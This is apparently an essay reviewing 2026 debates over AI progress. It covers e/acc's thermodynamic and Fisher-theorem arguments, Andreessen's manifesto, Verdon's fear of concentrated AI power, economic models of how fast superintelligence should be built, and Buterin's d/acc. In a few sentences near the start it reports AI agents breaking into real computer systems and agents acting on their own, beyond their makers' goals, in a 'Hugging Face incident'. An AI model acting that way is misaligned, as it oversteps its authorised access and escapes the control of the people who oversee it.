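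The results of 2026 have gone against the sceptics. Villarreal points out that AI models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and that AI agents have broken into real computer systems. "Machines could not do these sorts of things a year ago," he writes. He grants that most of the mathematics applied known techniques to new problems. But most human experts do that too, and an employer who needs a problem solved is unlikely to care whether the technique is new.

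Some of the sceptics' evidence was weak when they published it. In November 2025 El Louadi argued that AI research had diminishing returns, because annual gains on a well-known test had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores on that test can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as the models approached the maximum. El Louadi also said there were no observed cases of AI pursuing goals its makers don't share, a claim the Hugging Face incident makes hard to defend. He has a better case on runaway self-improvement, since neither a proof nor a break-in shows that an AI can keep redesigning itself without people.

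Other evidence is out of date. In November 2026, Luccioni and LaCroix cited a study of AI tools from early 2025, in which programmers expected the tools to make them 24 per cent faster but took 19 per cent longer. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, which would make it roughly seven times greater by the time Luccioni and LaCroix wrote. O'Neill and colleagues note that the trend may not hold for all real-world work. Even so, a study of tools that old is weak evidence of how much time programmers save now.

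A critic of capitalism can accept all this. Villarreal does, and he still thinks there is an AI bubble. The British railways of the 1840s worked, but many people who bought shares in them lost their money. A critic can also hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face incident without denying that its agents acted on their own, just as dog owners may have to pay for bites because dogs do things their owners didn't tell them to do.

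Better AI changes which criticisms matter most. If the machines were as crude as *n+1* said, workers would mainly need protection from employers who believed exaggerated marketing, and talk of superintelligence might well distract from that. But if AI can do skilled work, employers have a sound financial reason to replace people, and workers need to know how capable it will become as much as anyone does.

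## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics, 2022–2026

Left-wing critics who accept that AI works worry about who owns such a powerful technology. Effective accelerationists also think it works, and they want more of it sooner. Their movement, e/acc for short, began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users, including bayeslord and Beff Jezos, whose pseudonym is a play on the name of Amazon's founder. The movement's name is a dig at effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos has admitted that his announcement on Twitter was partly a joke.

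Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist then working at Google. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he says he felt watched at work and wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job. He also thought fear of AI was the only ideology in the San Francisco Bay Area. Twitter rewarded extreme opinions, so he played a character who took the opposite extreme. His longer texts and interviews are a fairer basis for judging his ideas than his tweets.

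The movement grew in 2023. ChatGPT had made AI famous, and in March over a thousand people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Supporters of e/acc included the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator. In October Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints". In December Forbes identified Jezos as Verdon, who confirmed it and began to publicise Extropic, his company developing energy-efficient AI chips.

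Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) came out that month. Its author, an extropian since the 1990s, welcomes e/acc as a revival of extropian optimism. He likes Verdon's remark that e/acc is a framework people can "fork", meaning copy and take in a new direction, as programmers do with software.

### From atoms to free markets

Verdon and bayeslord set out their philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a quickly written list of points. The argument runs roughly as follows:

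1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and turns more of it into entropy (roughly, disorder, usually in the form of waste heat).
2. Life is a case of this, because living things use energy to copy themselves. Intelligence is another, because it helps them find more energy.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and they compete for resources.
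4. Capitalism moves resources to the organisations that are most useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence.
5. Governments can't steer such a system well. Their models are too simple, information loses detail on its way up, and one corrupt person at the top can misdirect everything below.
6. People should therefore help the process along, and they needn't insist that whatever carries it forward is biological.

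Steps 4 and 5 are close to ideas in Land and Hayek, and a footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon and bayeslord add the physics, which they use to argue that growth is more than a personal preference, because the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. They call this following the "will of the universe".

### What England proved

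The physicist Jeremy England (2012) asked in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* how much heat a thing must give off to copy itself. If each replicator, such as a bacterium, copies itself at a rate g and reverts to its ingredients at a rate δ, a population that starts at n(0) grows as n(t) = n(0)e^((g−δ)t).

A process that gives off heat is hard to run backwards. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc's physics, illustrates this with billiards. Friction with the cloth slows the balls and warms the table. To replay the shot in reverse, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat as perfectly timed kicks. England compares the chance that a replicator makes a copy with the chance of the reverse, and concludes that

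βΔq + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ).

Here Δq is the heat given off in making one copy, and β converts it into units of entropy at the surrounding temperature. Δs_int is the change in entropy inside the replicators. The left side is therefore the total entropy that copying produces. If a replicator copies itself a thousand times faster than it falls apart, each copy must produce at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units. Doubling the growth rate raises this minimum by only about 0.7.

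The inequality sets the minimum heat a replicator must give off to grow at a given rate, much as there is a minimum amount of fuel needed to lift an aircraft to 10,000 metres. An aircraft that burns twice as much may have a worse engine. Similarly, the inequality allows a replicator that gives off more heat to grow faster, but does not require it to. A kettle gives off about twenty times as much heat as a resting person but does not replicate.

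The formula doesn't favour intelligence either. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) points out that, for a given amount of heat, a more durable or more organised replicator has a lower maximum growth rate. Brains are extremely organised, so if anything the formula implies that complex organisms are harder to copy.

The bound may not apply to replicators at all. According to *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), the laws of thermodynamics don't allow a replicator both to copy itself and to fall back into its ingredients in the way the bound requires. Roughly, copying starts with one replicator and ends with two, so its exact reverse must start with two, and a single replicator that falls apart by itself is going through a different process.

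### Whether energy flows favour intelligence

Verdon and bayeslord rely more on a later idea of England's, dissipative adaptation, which doesn't require anything to copy itself. Marbles in the dents of a constantly shaken tray illustrate the idea. A marble that picks up enough energy hops over a ridge into a deeper dent, loses the energy as heat when it lands, and can't easily hop back. After many such hops, the arrangement of the marbles comes to reflect which moves absorbed energy well. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) offers a "plausibility argument" that complicated matter behaves like this too, and presents the wider claim as a hypothesis to test on things like sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes.

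*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but finds in it four factors that affect which of two outcomes is more likely: how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily each could revert, how much energy is dissipated on the way, and how consistent that amount is. Only the amount of energy dissipated supports e/acc, and any of the other factors may outweigh it.

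The critique then applies the theory to a tree. Sunlight that hits a leaf becomes sugar and eventually heat, while sunlight that hits bare soil becomes heat at once. The total heat is about the same, so the tree gains no advantage from dissipation. Mercury has no life and is smaller than Earth, but it is closer to the Sun and receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it supplies energy.

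Dissipation is also a poor indicator of intelligence. Painting a desert black would make it turn more sunlight into heat. A data centre running a pointless loop can turn as much electricity into heat as one searching for a cancer drug.

Biologists find some links between dissipation and success. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024) models molecules that correct errors as they copy themselves. Mechanisms that dissipate more energy can correct the same number of errors with less delay, so selection for fast copying can favour them. But *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) notes that more dissipation sometimes means worse performance. Whether dissipation helps depends on the mechanism, so judging whether AI companies are likely to keep growing would require studying how they work.

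Intelligence helps some creatures, most obviously humans, find energy, but bacteria have thrived without it for over three billion years. Verdon and bayeslord would need to explain why the process that produced both is heading towards intelligent life.

### Fisher's theorem and the careless firms

The other scientific result in the *Notes* is what the British statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher called, in 1930, the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under the usual form of the theorem, a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ. If every member reproduces equally well, selection cannot raise the average. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that a civilisation should keep as much variance as it can in its technologies, companies and laws.

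*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* lists conditions for the theorem, including an infinitely large population and no mutations, and says that they generally don't hold. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) explains that Fisher was describing only the part of the change due to selection, with the environment held constant. In a forest, for example, taller trees get more light and leave more seedlings. After many generations all the trees are taller, but each gets about as much light as its ancestors did, because its neighbours have grown too. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) concludes that variance in fitness causes change but may not cause "progress", in the sense of higher average fitness.

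An example with firms shows what the theorem means when its conditions hold. Suppose half of a market belongs to careless firms that grow 20 per cent a year, and half to careful firms that grow 10 per cent. After t years the careless firms are (1.2/1.1)ᵗ times the size of the careful ones. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) gives the exact rule for changes from one year to the next: average fitness, where fitness is the factor by which a firm grows, rises by the variance divided by the average. At the start the average is 1.15 and the variance is 0.0025, so average growth rises by 0.0025/1.15, or about 0.22 percentage points.

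| Year | Market share of careless firms | Average growth | Rise over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 0.22 points |
| 10 | 70% | 17.0% | 0.18 points |
| 25 | 90% | 19.0% | 0.08 points |
| 50 | 99% | 19.9% | 0.01 points |

The theorem holds in this market, and the careful firms have almost disappeared. The numbers would be the same if the careful firms had won, or if the winners had sold a better product. "Fitness" means whatever makes something spread, so selection in this market rewards only growth.

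The last column shows a problem for e/acc's policy. Selection uses up the variance it depends on, and by year 50 hardly any is left. An e/acc supporter can reply that new firms will bring new variety, which is true where starting a firm is cheap but less true in AI, where training a single model is very expensive.

More variance isn't always better, either. If the careful firms didn't grow at all, the variance would be four times as high, and average growth would rise by 0.9 points in the first year instead of 0.2, but it would start from 10 per cent instead of 15. The average would rise faster because the careful firms, which lose share to the others, would be doing worse.

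The law also affects which firms selection favours. Suppose that each year a tenth of the careless firms cause an accident and must pay damages that bankrupt them. As a group, the careless firms then grow by only 8 per cent a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), and after 50 years the careful firms have 71 per cent of the market. But if the accidents hurt every firm equally, they don't affect market shares, and the careless firms win as before. Selection therefore doesn't favour careful firms when a harm falls on everyone alike, as a catastrophe caused by AI would.

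The physicist Stephen Hsu, who hosts Manifold, raised a version of this worry with Verdon. He suggested that people afraid of AI would welcome as much variance as possible, provided the chance of disaster stayed very low. Verdon answered that this isn't possible, because whatever removes the worst outcomes also removes the unexpected breakthroughs. He compared it to investing, where people who keep their money out of the market are safe but never get rich.

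Investors do make this trade, however, by never staking everything on one bet. A bet that pays 1.5 times the stake nine times out of ten, and nothing otherwise, has an average return of 35 per cent. But someone who stakes everything on it twenty times in a row has only a 12 per cent chance of having anything left. San Francisco can withstand many failed start-ups because one failure doesn't bring down the others. Verdon's argument is a good one for experiments of that kind, but it doesn't cover an experiment that could end all the others.

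Verdon said on Manifold that people must "accelerate or die", since those who don't embrace technology will leave fewer descendants and have less influence. Hsu joked that anyone who disagrees can join the Amish. The Amish are a good counterexample, because they avoid much modern technology yet have large families and double in number roughly every twenty years.

### From what happens to what is good

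Even if the science had worked out and the universe did favour civilisations that use more and more energy, it wouldn't follow that we should use more. A reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines. He tells her it is the will of the universe that she die and let the nitrogen and carbon in her body feed younger living things. Her body may well feed them, but that gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

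This is the old objection, usually traced to David Hume, that a description of how things are can't by itself establish how they ought to be. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that nature also had a "penchant for infant death", which people decided to fight. It also points out that, just as someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, there is little sense in campaigning for something inevitable.

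Verdon answers that ethics needs something objective to measure. In the Manifold interview he says that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics. He regards pleasure and pain as unreliable signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and thinks a morality based on them leads to drugs and slot machines. He would rather measure how long civilisation can last and how much free energy (energy available to do useful work) it captures. He therefore wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use.

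This is a fair complaint about a crude ethics of pleasure, but being easy to measure doesn't make a thing valuable. A library's weight is easier to measure than the quality of its books, but it matters less. Pain also matters when it isn't a sign of danger. A migraine is worth curing even though it rarely kills anyone and so, on Verdon's account, is mostly a false alarm.

Verdon doesn't seem to hold this view consistently. Asked to describe the future he fears, he imagines a world government that uses a single AI to control what people think, and says "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". He adds that such a world would stagnate and might one day fail to stop an asteroid. But a person who would rather die than live under tyranny cares about freedom for its own sake, whatever it does for the survival of civilisation. Most people would agree with him without an argument from thermodynamics.

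Verdon compares critics who say that e/acc doesn't care enough about human beings to the people who attacked Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. But Galileo corrected a belief about where the planets are, and we can accept that the Earth goes round the Sun while still caring mainly about what happens on Earth.

Verdon and bayeslord want machines to carry the "light" of consciousness to the stars. They say there is no need to worry about highly intelligent machines that feel nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them. Their view depends heavily on this claim, for which the *Notes* give no evidence. Consciousness may have helped animals to survive, but engineers often get the same result by other means, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If unconscious machines turned out to be cheaper, the competition that e/acc recommends would favour them,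 and consciousness would die out.

### Andreessen's case

Andreessen's argument doesn't rely on this physics. He argues that economies can grow in only three ways, through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. He thinks markets are the best way to find it, because they use knowledge that planners don't have, and competition lowers prices until almost everyone can afford new technology. He wants people to have a thousand times more energy than rich countries use now, and thinks the world's population could reach 50 billion.

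He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, but in his version the machine "works for us", and people control it rather than serve as its temporary hosts. The *Notes* express no special loyalty to biological life, whereas he says that technology's mission is to advance life and wants many more people. An investor who adds "e/acc" to his name might hold either view, and the two imply different judgments of a future in which machines flourish and people don't.

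Andreessen is largely right about the history. Vaccines, electric light and better crops made life longer and easier, and companies supplied much of this for profit. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its value, while the rest goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

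That figure compares what creators gain with what everyone gains. It doesn't show that a new technology will do more good than harm, and creators often escape most of the harm too, as with the pollution from data centres. An average over past inventions is weak evidence about one that may be much more dangerous than the rest.

Andreessen's strongest moral claim is that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He is partly right, because if a program could find tumours that doctors miss, delaying it needlessly for a year would kill people. Regulators also tend to hear more about people harmed by a bad product than about those harmed by a delay. He thinks this happened with nuclear power, where excessive caution stopped the United States from building reactors. He has a point, since coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do for the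 same amount of electricity.

By the same standard, anyone who hurries and causes an avoidable disaster is also a murderer. We can't judge from this argument which mistake is more likely or worse, because that requires estimates of both risks. The argument also treats all AI alike, which Luccioni and LaCroix warn against. A government could approve the tumour program quickly and still make a lab wait before training a much more powerful general model.

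Andreessen doesn't discuss risk much. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. This is odd, because he says that technology can solve any material problem, and brakes, fire alarms and crash tests are technologies. So are methods for making AI systems do what people want. Other accelerationists accept this. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and bayeslord have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord calls "reliability engineering". They object to letting fear guide the whole industry.

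### Verdon on concentrated power

In 2026 Verdon's main worry is political. He told Manifold that "the greatest danger" is a large gap in AI power, because a company or country with far better AI could predict and control everyone else's behaviour. Even a well-meaning lab would be a target for people who want power, and he thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a good man who may be too trusting to see this risk. In Verdon's view, if a regulator allows only a few labs to build advanced AI, anyone who captures one of them gains that power over everyone else.

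His remedy is to spread the technology widely, through more open-source models, more competing labs and AI that people own and run themselves. He also proposes an equivalent of the Second Amendment, the American right to bear arms, for the computing power that AI needs. He rejects an international pause because he expects both China and the United States to cheat.

This argument doesn't depend on England or Fisher, and it is better than the ones that do. Many people who want AI to slow down share its fear of concentrated power. So does Vitalik Buterin, whose d/acc is meant to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. He debated Verdon in 2026 on the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. The argument also conflicts with Andreessen's confidence that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* makes a related criticism of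 him. Andreessen had answered worries about concentrated power by noting how many people find AI useful, but a company could hardly gain that sort of power without a product people wanted.

Verdon has also softened his view of government. He used to favour "pure decentralization" but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that since little information reaches the top of a society, only simple instructions should come back down. His example is the US Federal Reserve, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. For AI, he still thinks no regulation is best until people understand the technology better.

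This concession weakens step 5 of the *Notes*, the claim that society is too complicated for anyone to steer. A simple limit doesn't require a detailed model of society. A town can set a speed limit without predicting where each driver is going. A cap or tax on the computing power used to train an AI model would likewise be a single number, like the one the Federal Reserve sets. The complexity of society is therefore not a good reason to oppose such a cap, though Verdon may have good ones.

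Going faster also probably wouldn't narrow the gap in AI power that he fears. Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capabilities double every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If they double every three months, the same lead makes it four times as capable. Open-source releases could shorten the lead, in which case acceleration might not harm the balance. But if rivals stay the same number of months behind, speeding up the whole field makes the strongest lab more dominant. Someone whose greatest fear is this gap should care most about how quickly everyone else catches up, and might even want the leader to wait.

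## Whether faster development is better: the models, 2003–2026

Andreessen says that people will die if AI is slowed down. Researchers can estimate how many lives a slowdown would lose and how many it might save, and Bostrom was working on this problem nearly twenty years before e/acc existed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by noting that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the 10 trillion or so stars in our local supercluster could support 10²³ people. For every second that settling them is delayed, more than 10 trillion people who could have lived would never exist.

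Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care about safety first, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses the same share on average. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he concludes that cutting the risk by one point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

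The comparison leaves out the other risks people run while they wait, which are the main drawback of delay for anyone who takes the long view. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. At that rate, nature would need at least 8,700 years to cancel out a gain of one percentage point. But if nuclear weapons and engineered diseases add a risk of one in a thousand a year, the gain is gone after ten years.

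Bostrom also counts people who may never exist. Many philosophers think we do nothing wrong by failing to create someone, however happy they would have been. Bostrom grants that a person who cares only about people now alive has to weigh safety against speed, since those people will die of old age if the benefits come too late.

### The count for people now alive

About 60 million of the world's 8.1 billion people die each year, or 0.74 per cent. If advanced AI would end all these deaths, delaying it by a year would allow 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.1 billion people, so lowering its probability by 0.74 percentage points would save 60 million lives on average. A one-year delay therefore saves lives overall if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.74 percentage points.

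| Assumption | Lives lost in a year's delay | Lives lost in extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths | 60 million | 8.1 billion | 0.74 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8.1 billion | 0.074 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and 8.1 trillion future people count | 60 million | about 8.1 trillion | 0.0007 points |

The future population in the last row is modest, at 8.1 billion people per century for 100,000 years, but it makes the break-even figure a thousand times smaller.

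The first row also favours speed by counting lives instead of years of life. Most people who die are old. If AI cured their diseases but didn't stop ageing, each might gain ten more years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years lowers the break-even figure to about 0.19 points. It falls further if doctors can use existing AI to find some of the cures during the delay.

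The value of a delay also depends on how much a year of safety research reduces the risk. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent and the research would remove a tenth of it, the delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, well above 0.74. If the risk is 1 per cent, the same research lowers it by only 0.1 points, and on the first row's assumptions the delay loses more lives than it saves. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about speed because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

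### How much risk extra wealth is worth

AI might also make people much richer, and in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for that. In the simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off, keeping its wealth and facing no further risk.

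What Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death implies that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. If another year of AI brings 10 per cent more consumption and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because a second car adds less to life than the first, while being alive remains just as good.

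How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. Doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. When consumption is c times today's level, the ratio is 6 + ln c for γ = 1 and 7c − 1 for γ = 2. Setting each expression equal to 10 gives the level of consumption at which to stop.

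| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Economists disagree about γ, and a small change in it is enough to shift the recommended policy from accepting a one-in-three risk of everyone dying to being fairly cautious. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is.

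Longer lives change this result. In a simplified calculation with γ = 2, a year of life at today's consumption has a value of 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Unlimited wealth is therefore worth a one-off risk of at most one in seven, or 14 per cent. But if AI halved the death rate, people would live twice as long on average, which would be worth a risk of up to 50 per cent even if they got no richer. The acceptable risk is higher because an extra year of healthy life may be as good as the one before, whereas the value of extra wealth falls quickly. Someone who values later years less than earlier ones would accept a smaller risk.

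In Jones's model, the choice is between running a dangerous AI and switching it off, so waiting does not make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses that make AI safer. An August 2025 update reported that a coding error had affected the results on pausing, and that with the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

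### Whether speed shortens a dangerous period

In Jones's model, society is perfectly safe once it switches the AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that stopping technological progress is dangerous too, because the world already has nuclear weapons and may soon have easy ways to engineer a plague. If the risk in any year depends only on the current level of technology, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level.

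Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the risks add up to 0.5, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. If development is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78 per cent. People living through faster development may see risk rise more steeply than before, but they are more likely to survive the whole stage. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, sending the world back to 1924 might make the next year safer, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

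This works only if the danger eventually fades. If every later technology is at least as dangerous, extinction will eventually come at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner hope the danger will fade because richer people will pay more for safety. In Jones's example with γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption today but thirteen once consumption has doubled, which makes his society cautious about AI. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same effect means that risk could rise and then fall as countries grow richer, as some kinds of pollution have done.

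Wealth may not be enough, however. One objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, was that countries can build dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they are. The same problem arises in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where nothing makes a rich team less afraid of losing.

A second condition is that the things that make people safer have to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which risk at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², which falls at the same rate however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the risks add up to 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the risks add up without limit and the chance is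 zero. Laws, treaties and safety research could all be part of this factor if they don't speed up when AI does.

The argument also depends on where the risk comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate the risk of being at some level of technology from the risk of moving to the next. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes an accident of the second kind. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and fallout killed or injured people far away. The same test would have been just as dangerous a year earlier or later, so speed by itself makes no difference to risks of this kind. But if the designers had spent another year checking how the bomb's lithium would behave, they might have found their mistake.

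AI probably carries both kinds of risk. Models already in use can help criminals, and training a much more capable one could produce something nobody expected. Getting through the first danger quickly may mean taking less care over the second.

In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That is a good reason not to stop all technological progress, but it doesn't show that AI is developing too slowly. Growth can exceed the safest rate, and their simplest result doesn't cover unbalanced acceleration, such as a race in one technology.

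### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of what would be best for people who already exist, which he had touched on in 2003. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical breakthrough everyone now alive will eventually die.

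In his first calculation, he assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately with a risk x of killing everyone therefore increases expected life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would bring only 20 extra years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

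This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. These are his best delays under some of his assumptions:

| Fall in risk per year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
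| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety progress is fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work. When progress is very slow, waiting is often pointless. Delays are longest in between, when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

A weakness in the table favours faster development. Bostrom models 40 years of remaining life as a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he gives. Forty years may be right as an average, but most of those deaths lie decades ahead, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than his model implies.

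His assumed death rate makes the recommended wait much shorter. In his model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, his death rate of 2.5 per cent means launching after eight months, when the risk is 18.6 per cent. With the actual death rate of 0.74 per cent, people should wait more than eleven years, until the risk is about 6 per cent. The second wait would be a little shorter in practice, because people now alive would grow older during it and die at a higher rate.

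Other changes to the assumptions can make an early launch look better or worse. If people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, and safety research achieves nothing, a 50 per cent risk goes from being worth taking immediately to never being worth taking. A better quality of life after superintelligence favours an earlier launch. So does giving extra weight to the worst off, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often can't wait.

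Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Researchers can learn more about making a dangerous system safe once it exists, and they can use it to help with the work. He therefore recommends building the system quickly and pausing before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the system would arrive in five years by default and carry an initial risk of 20 per cent. The best plan in that case is to build it as soon as possible and then spend 1.3 years making it safe, which still means launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

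The plan requires someone to stop when the temptation to continue is strongest, with a finished system and rivals close behind. Bostrom acknowledges this, saying that a leading company could use up its lead on extra precautions, but that any lead is currently a matter of months. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.

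### Replies to Bostrom

Critics first objected to what Bostrom had left out. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit wrote that besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the wish to protect the young may be balanced by the wish to save ageing parents, and that he was working out one moral view without claiming it was the whole truth. Concern for relatives may well balance out in this way, but the wish for humanity to continue favours caution, and no matching wish favours speed.

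Another commenter argued that if every earlier generation had been willing to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of living for centuries, we probably wouldn't be here. Most people would find it much worse to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years than to take a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives that long, but the two are equally good in Bostrom's first calculation.

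Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* adds the objection that nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence, whereas a patient chooses whether to have an operation. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He wants at least a solid majority of humanity to agree before anyone goes ahead.

Bostrom answered Kulveit that a doctor can work out the odds of an operation without deciding whether the patient should have it. That is fair, and Bostrom says in his paper that it doesn't support any particular policy on its own. But most of the people who might launch a superintelligence work for a handful of companies, and they would be taking the risk for everyone else too.

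Some commenters agreed with Bostrom's values but still opposed haste. One thought the risk of ruin was well over 50 per cent and pointed out that in Bostrom's own tables, a pause of several years is the better choice in many such cases. Another said that Bostrom had missed outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If such outcomes are likely, longer lives are a reason for more caution, because a bad outcome would last longer.

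### Buterin's argument about direction

All these models use a single speed for AI or for technology as a whole. Yet Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the danger of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a programme around this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), his response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that needless delay is harmful, but he thinks some kinds of technology make the world better much more reliably than others.

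Buterin calls the programme d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, and also for decentralisation and democracy. When deciding what to speed up, he asks whether a technology makes it easier to protect people than to attack them, and whether it works without handing control to a few. Air filters meet both tests. They protect everyone in a room from a new virus, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and nobody can use them to hurt people. He also wants software that is harder to break into, tools that help people judge what they read online, and infrastructure that keeps working when a central supplier fails.

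He thinks the pursuit of profit alone won't lead companies to these technologies. Suppose a £100 air filter would prevent £60 worth of illness among the people in an office and another £80 worth among the families and strangers they would have infected. The filter is worth £140, but the office won't pay more than £60, so nobody installs one. In a talk published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh similarly argued that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

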